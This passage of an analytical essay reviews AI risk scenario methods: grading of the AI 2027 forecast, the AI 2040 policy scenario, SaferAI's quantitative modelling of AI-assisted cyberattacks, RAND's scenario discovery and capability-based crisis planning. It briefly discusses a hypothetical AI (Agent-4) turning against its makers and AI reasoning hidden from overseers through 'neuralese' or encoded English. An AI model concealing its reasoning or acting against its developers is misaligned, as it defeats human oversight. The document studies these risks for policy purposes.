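The overall figure would have been 75 per cent if the team had averaged over individual predictions. It averaged over categories instead, because seven of its fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power. The length of coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the corrected curve, or 0.66 times the pace predicted by the mistaken curve that readers originally saw.

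One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A grader explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the *start* of 2025, after a new study found that AI tools slowed some programmers down. Progress during the year may therefore have been better than the score suggests.

If everything continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would move those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

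These grades are useful, and few scenario writers have opened their work to similar grading. But the grades mainly measure how well the team extended existing trends. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI like Agent-4 would turn against its makers, or how a government would respond. Suppose a reader thinks such an AI is as likely to be loyal as disloyal. OpenAI's annualized revenue would have reached about 20 billion dollars in 2025 either way, so the reader has no reason to change their estimate of the AI's loyalty.

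The grades may not even resolve disagreements about when advanced AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect AGI late because they think test scores are a poor guide to it, not because they expect the scores to rise slowly. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the AI company Mechanize differ in this way. Two forecasters can therefore make the same predictions for 2025 and get the same grades, yet disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive.

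### Which details the conclusion depends on

A story doesn't show which details its conclusion depends on, as the team admits, and debates can get stuck on details that don't affect it. A reader can tell them apart by replacing one detail at a time with a plausible alternative, revising any later events that no longer fit, and checking whether the conclusion or the best option has changed. Deleting a detail is less informative, because the story needs something in its place.

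If replacing a detail with an alternative doesn't change which option is best, the detail only makes the story easier to read, and its probability doesn't matter. If the best option does change, the detail needs its own evidence. The reader should try several alternatives, because the conclusion may depend on a broader claim than the one in the text.

The conclusion to test is that, in October 2027, OpenBrain faces a dangerous choice between using an AI it can't trust and losing its lead to China.

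In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in under two hours by copying about 4 per cent of the model from each of about 25 servers. The committee would face the same choice in October if the spies had used 50 servers and taken a week. But the details may matter to OpenBrain's head of security, because a limit on how fast each server can send data would defeat some versions of the theft and not others.

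In the story, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. If it were two years behind, OpenBrain could stop using Agent-4 for several months, investigate it and still be ahead. The conclusion depends on the gap being short, but not on it being exactly two months, since three would cause much the same problem. According to the grading, the real gap between the leading American companies in 2025 was smaller than in the story, so a company that paused alone might lose its lead to an American rival even if China were far behind.

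From March 2027, OpenBrain's systems reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers, instead of English. If they still reasoned in honest English, staff could notice much earlier that something was wrong, and the team says that its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". The team also lists other developments that would have the same effect as neuralese, such as an efficient artificial language or English that hides its real meaning. The story's conclusion therefore depends on humans being unable to follow the AI's reasoning, not on neuralese specifically.

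The broader claims are more probable than the details and more useful to a decision maker. A government can monitor how far apart the leading companies are and whether their staff can still read their models' reasoning, but it would gain little from watching for a theft from exactly 25 servers.

### A detailed plan from 2026

The AI Futures Project published the policy scenario it had promised, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026, and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Several companies in different countries develop AI slowly and openly. Kokotajlo told Axios that these companies should reveal everything except the weights, the numbers needed to run their models.

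This scenario is much more decision-relevant than *AI 2027*. It names the governments that must act and describes what they should do each year, but it assumes they do it. When an interviewer at Lawfare joked that this was convenient, Kokotajlo agreed and described the scenario as a vehicle for the team's recommendations. It can therefore show whether the plan would work if governments adopted it, but not whether they would adopt it.

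The reception was mixed, and much of the praise was for the detail. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who had helped with the team's previous scenario, welcomed this one as a road map. A reader who admired how the scenario worked through each step still found its politics underdeveloped. The scenario assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI safety and rivalry with China as one problem, and it leaves out the possibility that the government takes over the AI companies. In a forum thread on *AI 2040*, another reader wondered who such scenarios were for, since much of this one seemed too strange to persuade politicians.

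The team also included shorter sketches of other plans. According to *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a column by the company Timewell, these range from racing at full speed to Plan S, an indefinite halt. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo said he had given these sketches less detail and left their endings open. He also said Plan S was a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

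This uneven treatment makes it hard to choose between the plans. Plan A may look better partly because the team worked out its difficulties and proposed solutions to some of them, including for the technology to check compliance. The team did not examine Plan S as closely, so it had less chance to find out whether that plan would fail or to improve it. A government seriously considering both would need to see them written out in similar detail, with the same budget and the same uncooperative rivals.

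## Breaking a path to harm into steps that can be estimated

A story such as *AI 2027* can show how a disaster might unfold, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm to expect. One way to find out is to divide the path to harm into steps, estimate each one and combine the results. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risk, published a method for this in December 2025. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts this work among the few publications that such modelling is based on.

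### Attempts, success and harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that the whole chain succeeds × harm from each success

For deliberate misuse, the number of attempts can be split into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack four hospital suppliers a year, succeed 30 per cent of the time and cause a million dollars of damage per success. The expected harm is 50 × 4 × 0.3 × 1 = 60 million dollars a year. If AI let each group attack twice as often and raised its success rate to 45 per cent, the expected harm would rise to 180 million dollars a year. A company that tested only how well its AI could hack would miss the doubling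 in attempts.

Most AI companies use a simpler approach, testing what a model can do and adding safeguards once it passes a set level of ability. Murray and colleagues object that this leaves the risk unmeasured, so nobody knows how far the safeguards reduce it. They point to American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator can apply such a limit only if someone estimates the risk in the same units.

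The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each one into attempts, steps and harm.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using incident records, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose measures of AI ability, usually benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and match them to the estimates.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
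6. Combine the answers by simulation, which gives a range for the total harm instead of a single figure.

In the fifth step, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

To choose the scenarios, SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and attack method. It took the attackers from a RAND scale with five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states, the targets from official lists of critical industries, and the methods from a list drawn from real incidents. There were 560 combinations, which is what five levels of attacker, 16 industries and seven methods would produce.

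The team favoured combinations that had been common in the past. It removed implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and kept those in which it expected AI to make a real difference by making attacks more successful, more numerous or able to reach better-defended victims. Dropping near-duplicates left nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Four of them form two pairs, and the scenarios within each pair differ only in the size of the target, so that the team could see whether AI helps attackers target larger victims.

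Murray and colleagues concede that relying on history biases the selection towards familiar attacks. Experts had suggested stranger ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars on its own. Murray and colleagues argue that novel attacks would probably be a small part of the risk over the 12 months they were considering. That is reasonable for a company's yearly review, but it doesn't help someone planning for a catastrophe that has never happened.

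The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues wanted a total to compare with the level of risk that society accepts, but each scenario needed so much detail for a credible estimate that they had to give up some breadth.

### What finer steps gain and lose

Murray and colleagues discuss at unusual length how finely to divide a path to harm. They want each step to be small enough to estimate but still faithful to how events happen.

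Experts can estimate a narrow step more easily because they have fewer things to weigh at once. Narrow steps are also easier to match to benchmarks, which usually test narrow skills. Estimating each step separately shows where an attack is most likely to fail, and therefore where a safeguard or further research would do the most good. A single estimate of whether the whole attack succeeds doesn't help a defender decide which step to spend money on.

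The main drawback of listing steps is that the list leaves things out. An expert judging whether a state could get into a network can draw on knowledge of many past break-ins without naming the method used in each. But once the analyst specifies the steps, the estimate covers only the listed methods.

Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step. Suppose one expert pictures a fast attack that easily passes the first step but usually fails at the second, and gives the steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Another pictures a slow, careful attack and gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Each expert thinks the attack has a 27 per cent chance of success. If the analyst averages their answers for each step and then multiplies, the result is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which neither expert believes and which fits neither attack. SaferAI reduces this problem by using only one expert's numbers in each run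 of the simulation. This works if each expert keeps the same kind of attack in mind throughout.

Finally, more detailed models take longer to build. A single model can require up to a month of part-time work from experts, and few people know enough about both AI and the risk in question to build one.

### When to split a step and when to stop

The general rule is to keep splitting until an expert can estimate each part and the parts cover the different ways in which AI could help. The method paper and its companion study of cyberattacks add more specific rules. An analyst should split a step if AI tests give meaningfully different results for different ways of carrying it out, and should leave it whole if:

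- data exist on how often the step succeeds but not on how attackers did it, so that choosing the parts would add more error than it removed;
- the attackers' methods are largely unknown, as with many state operations;
- the step nearly always succeeds, so splitting it would hardly change the result.

The chain should leave out steps that help an attacker but aren't necessary, steps whose failure the model already counts elsewhere, and steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.

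Whether a step is necessary depends on how the harm is defined. In the first section's cyberattack, ruined backups are necessary if the harm is a three-week stoppage, but not if it is a stoppage of any length. An analyst therefore needs a definition of the harm before applying the rules, and the person making the decision should choose it.

These rules cover whether a risk model can be estimated and whether it captures the effect of AI, which suits a developer that wants to know how dangerous its AI model is. They don't cover whether splitting a step could change a decision, so a health ministry deciding on a second supplier would need to add a rule for that. It might leave the whole break-in as one step and split the recovery instead, because its choice depends on how long the software is unavailable.

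### A worked example of the missing route

Suppose an analyst asks a panel how likely a criminal group is to succeed in shutting down a hospital supplier, and the panel answers 40 per cent. The analyst then divides the attack into four necessary steps and asks for the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 |
| C | 0.9 |
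| D | 0.6 |
| **All four** | **0.30** |

The panel may have been thinking of a route that the list omits. If the group could also succeed by an independent route with a probability of 0.14, the overall probability would be 1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.14), or about 0.40, which would explain the gap. Or the panel may have overestimated the probability of the whole attack or, as in the dispute over multiple-stage estimates, underestimated the probabilities of the individual steps. The analyst has to ask the panel what it had in mind.

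Modellers usually allow for missing routes with a "leak" term, an extra probability that the harm happens in some way not listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. In the example, leaving it out would lower the estimated chance of success from 0.40 to 0.30, which may be tolerable when the other numbers are so uncertain.

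It is a much bigger problem for anyone judging a safeguard. If a developer makes step D impossible, the model's estimate of the chance of success falls to zero, but the true chance is still 0.14, about a third of what it was. It could be higher if the criminals notice that the first route has closed and put more effort into the other.

The missing route also distorts the estimated effect of AI. If AI raises the probability of step D from 0.6 to 0.9, attacks succeed 1.5 times as often in the four-step model. With the other route included, they succeed only about 1.3 times as often. If AI mainly helps with the unlisted route, the model shows no increase. An analyst could guard against both errors by asking the panel to estimate the overall probability as well as each step, and using any gap the panel can explain to set the leak term.

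### What the cyber study built

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to the nine scenarios. They took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad tactics, each with many specific techniques. They decided against modelling a typical computer network in detail because they thought one network could not represent all the others, little data existed at that level, and experts would have to supply too many estimates.

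Even the coarser models took a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated only one of the nine models, in which a moderately capable group attacks a small firm with ransomware. That model had ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers meant 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds.

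To save effort, the team didn't ask how AI would change any probability that was already at least 85 per cent. This makes sense for a single step, since raising 0.85 to 1 multiplies the chance of overall success by at most 1.18. But with six such steps, AI could make success up to 2.7 times as likely, and this increase would not appear in the model.

For the other models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five invented experts. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk by much more, in places by over ten times as much. Eight of the nine models therefore use estimates that may be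 far too low.

### What it found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The estimates rose further when the team assumed an AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks it used. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, and no single factor, such as the number of attackers or their success rate, explained the increase across the models.

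In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. The second reason doesn't concern AI's effect on attackers, so these two results are weak evidence that AI hinders them.

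The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Yet most of the method's detail goes into estimating the probability of success, where the experts were closest to agreement. Dividing that probability into even finer steps would not settle a large disagreement about how many groups will attack.

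Some evidence suggests that experts can catch bad inputs. SaferAI altered three of the 12 probabilities in a model of attacks without AI, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer and three numbers, and it did not cover attacks that use AI. In the main study, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI estimate, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

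Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They suggest the numbers are useful for showing where experts disagree and for making claims that later evidence can contradict. For example, one of their models predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can do all the tasks in BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. Security firms should be able to check whether this happens.

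The models may also be least reliable for the worst outcomes. Each expert's range reflects uncertainty about the average harm, not about how bad a single year could be, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risks that come mostly from rare, extreme events. They recommend modelling those separately.

### Rough bands instead of precise estimates

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) prefer coarser numbers. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how failures could lead to disaster and estimate the likelihood and severity of each sequence. The paper argues that many AI risks have little or no history, so an assessor should choose a broad probability band, such as a tenfold range, instead of a precise figure. The assessor also records the evidence and assumptions behind each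 choice.

Their breakdown is also coarser. Murray and colleagues describe the likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. But the search for hazards is wider, because assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming".

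In the hospital supplier example, 0.30 and 0.40 both fall in the band from 0.1 to 1, so an assessor could overlook the missing route and still choose the right band. But a safeguard that cut the probability from 0.40 to 0.20 would also leave it in that band. The band is also too wide to settle a decision whose threshold is 0.15. Bands are therefore better for sorting large risks from small ones than for choosing between two safeguards.

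Bands also work badly with long chains of steps. If an assessor knows each of four probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the product of the four could vary by a factor of 10,000. An assessor who uses bands should keep the number of steps small or assign a single band to the whole pathway.

Touzet and colleagues give the UK's National Risk Register as an example of a middle course. It places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one chart of likelihood and impact.

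The choice may depend on the type of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident data, while experts on biological attacks have no comparable record and must reason about events that have not happened. A precise probability for each step is therefore harder to defend for biological attacks. SaferAI hopes its method will also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control is also difficult to estimate because there is no level of risk without AI to use as a baseline.

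### What the European code requires

The European code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail but sets no minimum number and does not define a step, so the developer has to decide both.

Signing the code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can now enforce the Act's rules for these developers through its AI Office, which may have to judge whether the level of detail was appropriate.

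The rules for splitting steps would give the developer and the office something specific to discuss. The developer could explain that it did not split a step because data exist only on the overall outcome, and the office could check whether that is true. A claim that the scenario was detailed enough would be harder to check.

### How specific developers' scenarios are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents in which 12 developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. For risk modelling, Meta scored 41 per cent and xAI 31 per cent, while the other ten scored between 4 and 29 per cent. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways.

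In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI breaks into a well-defended company's network and carries out the whole attack by itself, to demand a ransom or steal valuable secrets. It does so quickly, or for much less than the service would cost on the black market. Meta links this scenario to a testable ability, solving complex hacking exercises as well as a professional.

This scenario is precise about the target's defences and gives Meta a reason to run a particular test. But it doesn't identify the attackers or estimate how many would try, so nobody could use it to calculate the expected harm. xAI went further for one risk, describing five steps by which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues consider this the best example in the industry.

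None of the 12 developers published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere rated various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA had a formula for scoring risks, but neither applied its ratings to specific scenarios. More broadly, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

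Stelling and colleagues graded published commitments, so a company with detailed private models could score badly. They work for SaferAI, which promotes the kind of modelling the criteria reward and helped write the framework of G42, one of the 12 developers. They also assessed an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Their findings about what the documents lacked are more reliable than the exact percentages.

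Developers also have reasons to publish less detail. A precise description of a path to a weapon could help someone follow it. Detailed scenarios also make a developer's commitments more specific, and so easier to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to a million dollars for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation.

Confidential reporting would avoid part of this problem. Developers that sign the European code must submit their frameworks to the AI Office, so they could include steps and estimates they would not publish. The office could then ask which step each safeguard is meant to stop and what the developer assumed about the routes it left out.

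## Finding the scenarios in which a policy fails

Unlike the methods described so far, which start with a scenario, robust decision making starts with a policy that someone is considering. Analysts use a computer to simulate the policy in many possible futures and look for those in which it fails. They then build the scenario from the conditions those futures have in common.

### Starting with the policy

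Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND book, wanted planners to stop asking what the long-term future will bring and to ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the work as a cycle of four steps:

1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, their options and the factors they are uncertain about.
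2. Analysts run a computer model of a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for conditions that separate the failures from the successes. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. They compare ways of fixing the weakness, and the group either adopts one or returns to the first step with a revised policy.

*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines a scenario found this way as a set of future states of the world in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Such a scenario is always tied to a decision, because analysts can't search for it without a policy and a definition of failure. It can still be irrelevant if they test a policy that nobody is seriously considering. Scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project's practice of writing a story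 around a policy, has a similar aim but examines one future at a time.

### A water plan and an insurance law

*A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied the idea to water management in California. RAND then used it with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on pumping 75 per cent more groundwater and using 600 per cent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change.

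RAND tested the plan up to 2030 in 200 simulated futures. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 per cent above its best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures. Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: rainfall and snowfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

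This scenario has three conditions and no characters or plot, yet the agency learned from it what to monitor. RAND then tested revised plans. If the agency kept the same early investments but checked every five years for a developing shortage and responded to any it found, failures dropped from 120 to about 30. The agency chose a plan that combined reviews with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, and that plan failed in 25 cases.

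Lempert and colleagues don't report how many of the original 120 failures met all three conditions, so a reader can't tell what share of the failures the scenario covers. They are also describing the success of their own method. Still, they can name a decision maker, a plan and a change to that plan, which few writers on AI scenarios can do.

Their other case depended on what politicians would do. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Nobody knew whether a future Congress would also compensate property owners who had no insurance, so RAND tried every level of compensation from nothing to 100 per cent. Of 17 uncertain factors, the level of compensation and the likelihood of an attack causing more than 40 billion dollars of damage best separated the futures in which the law saved taxpayers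 money from those in which it cost them money.

Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing, and concluded that the law would be costly. RAND found that the law saved money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the law and might have done so without RAND's analysis, but the analysis identified the assumption behind the disagreement.

### How the search works

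Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the search procedure in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). It usually relies on an algorithm called PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which works like this:

1. Start with a "box" that contains every simulated future.
2. For each uncertain factor, try cutting off a thin slice at the top or bottom of its range, such as the tenth of the futures with the most rain.
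3. Make the one cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until few futures remain, keeping a record of every box along the way.
5. Choose one of these boxes, and undo any cut that turns out to be unnecessary.
6. If many failures lie outside the chosen box, set its contents aside and search the rest for a second scenario.

In the fifth step, the analyst and the decision maker, not the computer, choose how detailed the scenario should be.

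### Coverage and density

Two measures help them choose:

coverage = failures that meet the conditions / all failures

density = failures that meet the conditions / all futures that meet the conditions

Suppose a rule requiring AI audits fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The search finds three conditions, in this order: AI improves quickly, the leading companies are close together, and auditors are scarce.

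| Conditions | Futures that meet them | Failures among these | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| One | 400 | 180 | 90% | 45% |
| Two | 200 | 150 | 75% | 75% |
| Three | 100 | 90 | 45% | 90% |

A regulator who reads only the three-condition scenario will see a situation where the rule nearly always fails, but will miss 110 of the 200 failures. The one-condition scenario leaves out only 20, but the rule works in more than half of the futures it describes.

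An extra condition can never raise coverage, for the same reason that a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts. It raises density only if it is related to failure. Suppose the third condition were that the head of the regulator is left-handed, and this was true in half of the 200 remaining futures. About 100 futures and 75 failures would be left, so coverage would fall to 37.5 per cent while density stayed at 75 per cent. A detail that lowers coverage without raising density makes the scenario rarer but no more informative about the policy, which is a more precise version of the complaint about implausible detail.

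The best number of conditions depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose the regulator can buy protection that costs 1 and always prevents the failure, and buys it in exactly the futures that meet the conditions. If an unprotected failure costs 4, the total cost over the 1,000 futures is 480 with one condition, 400 with two and 540 with three, so two conditions are best. If a failure costs 10, the totals are 600, 700 and 1,200, so one condition is best. Once a failure costs more than 30, buying protection in every future is cheapest, so the regulator doesn't need the scenario.

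So the worse the failure is compared with the burden of protecting against it, the coarser the scenario should be. This calculation treats all 1,000 futures as equally likely and assumes that the regulator can see in time whether the conditions hold. Both assumptions may be false for AI, but the direction of the result is still useful in planning for a catastrophe, because missing a failure does much more harm than a false alarm.

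A real search can reach maximum density while missing many of the futures of interest. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, imitates Bryant and Lempert's work using 882 simulated futures, of which 89 are of interest. Its first box is defined by six conditions. All 45 futures in the box are of interest (a density of 100 per cent), but the other 44 futures of interest lie outside it (a coverage of 51 per cent).

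### Patterns that mislead

A search that tries many cuts will sometimes find a pattern that exists only by chance. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a set of slides, lists this among PRIM's drawbacks and recommends a test from Bryant and Lempert. For each condition, the analyst calculates how likely it is that so many failures would turn up if the condition were irrelevant. In the audit example, an irrelevant condition would leave about 75 failures among the last 100 futures, and the chance of finding 90 or more would be roughly 1 in 7,000. With a tenth as many futures, 9 failures out of 10 would be the same percentage, but the chance of finding at least that many would be about 1 in 4. The test is still lenient, because the algorithm has already picked the most striking cuts from many candidates.

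PRIM also sets a separate limit on each factor, which works badly when failure depends on how two factors compare. This happens in the earlier example of the regulator choosing between audits and an emergency shutdown power. With the losses given there, audits do worse than the shutdown power whenever the probability of losing control of a model exceeds 1/12 plus two-thirds of the probability of misuse. That threshold is 0.15 if the probability of misuse is 0.1, and about 0.28 if it is 0.3, so no single limit on the probability of losing control is right in both cases. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* proposes artificial test problems that expose this weakness, among others, and criticises earlier comparisons of algorithms as ad hoc and hard to reproduce.

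### The missing model of AI

The second of the four steps is the bigger obstacle for AI. The water agency had a model that could calculate shortages and costs from rainfall, but nobody has a trusted model that can calculate whether people will lose control of an AI system under a given policy and set of conditions.

Lempert and colleagues have a partial answer, since they use a model only to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, not to predict the future. That helps when the inputs are uncertain, such as the speed of AI progress, but not when the model leaves out the mechanism that matters. If the programmer assumes that a shutdown order always works, a policy based on shutdown orders will pass however many futures are simulated.

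Smaller models can still be useful. Analysts could run the regulator's table of losses with thousands of different probabilities and costs, and report which values make another option better than audits. They could also vary the inputs to SaferAI's models of cyberattacks to find the conditions under which a safeguard leaves too much risk.

The results also depend on which futures the analysts sample, and they can't discover a condition that they didn't vary. If RAND had tested the 2005 water plan using only the planners' assumptions, it would not have found that the plan was vulnerable to climate change. Density also changes with the sample, so it shouldn't be read as a probability. In the audit example, an analyst could add 200 futures in which AI improves quickly and the rule works, perhaps by trying a wider range of budgets. The density of the one-condition scenario would then fall from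 45 to 30 per cent, even though nothing about AI or the rule had changed.

The approach also has practical drawbacks. The National Research Council's *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (2012) mentions the work of adapting existing models to run many more times than usual, and the unfamiliar statistics needed to find a policy's weaknesses.

### Replacing the model with ratings

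*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) describes a pilot that tries to work without the missing model by asking people instead. It starts from what a government can do in a crisis. Defence planners use this approach, called capability-based planning, to choose abilities that would be valuable in many situations, not only the one they consider most likely. A government can decide who would detect a stolen or escaped AI model, and who could legally cut off its computing power, without forecasting when the theft or escape will happen.

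The pilot covers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. Within each class, the team did a small morphological analysis, varying three factors with two values each. For cyberattacks, the factors were whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. When several published scenarios fitted the same combination of values, the team preferred the more severe ones.

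Three factors with two values each give eight combinations, so four classes should produce 32 scenarios. The paper never gives that total. Its limitations section refers to 28 scenarios and one chart caption to 29, so some combinations may have no scenario.

The team listed 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system where people are using it. For every scenario, a rater decides whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The researchers did the rating themselves, and it took so long that they rated only 13 capabilities, each at most twice.

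They then ranked the 13 under five decision rules, according to the share of scenarios in which each capability passed.

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | it helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
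| No substitute | it helps at least partly, and the response fails without it |
| Worst case | it meets the no-substitute rule in an existential scenario |

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept, for example by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis.

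But much of this agreement comes from the rules themselves. Four of the five count a capability even if it helps only partly, so a broadly useful one will tend to do well under all four. The decisive-only rule changed the order, so a government that wants to stop a crisis, and not merely manage it, gets different advice. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing an AI system in use passed in 32 per cent, the highest share.

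The number of capabilities that had no substitute varied as much between scenarios of the same class as between classes. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were irreplaceable, while none were in a power-concentration scenario about winning the race to AGI. If this is right, planning for "loss of control" in general means ignoring differences as large as those between loss of control and a biological attack, and the more detailed scenarios are worth the effort.

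There is little evidence for it, though. Each capability has so few ratings that some of the variation may come from the raters. Each combination also has at most one scenario, so nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the factor or from something peculiar to that story. Scenario discovery would need many futures per combination to calculate a meaningful density. Unlike robust decision making, which defines scenarios by the failures it finds, the pilot fixes its scenarios before testing anything.

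Preparation needs differed more clearly by class of scenario. The gap between the capabilities that scenarios required and those a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. Governments already have institutions for outbreaks and hacking.

The team calls its numbers illustrative. It acknowledges that ratings of what would work are informed guesses where no state has acted, and that other researchers would have chosen other classes and factors. It also acknowledges that the method doesn't measure what any actual government can do, set a budget or specify when to invest, and that completing it would take thousands of judgements. The team also tried using a language model to produce ratings, but says that someone must first check such ratings against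 experts' judgement.

Finally, the team compared its library with the UK government's five worlds for 2030 and found that every scenario could occur in at least two of them, sometimes in a weakened form. That standard is easy to meet, and the library fits Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, so a government that expects slow progress would have less use for it.

### Twelve scenarios out of fifteen

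Such methods count scenarios, so their results depend on which scenarios the library contains. In the 2000s, the US government used 15 National Planning Scenarios to draw up a list of the capabilities it needed for emergencies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, so the list favoured terrorism over other threats.

If every scenario counts equally, a capability that helps only against terrorism passes in 80 per cent of that set, and one that helps in all the other emergencies passes in 20 per cent. By choosing how many scenarios to write about each threat, the planners in effect treated terrorism as four times as likely as all the other emergencies combined, though they may have thought they were avoiding probabilities.

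The set also went on shaping the list long after the threats had changed, which is why Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit a library at dates or events agreed in advance. They state openly that their own library gives each of the four classes about equal weight and favours severe cases. A reader who thinks biological attacks deserve twice the weight can recalculate the ranking if the team publishes the ratings for each scenario.

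### Preparing without scenarios

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they doubt that anyone can soundly estimate the probability of AI catastrophes. They therefore want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, through measures that make sense under many views of AI. For instance, they would counter AI-written phishing messages mainly with defences such as mail filters, and much less by restricting the AI model. They also argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes society more fragile, because one failure can affect everyone.

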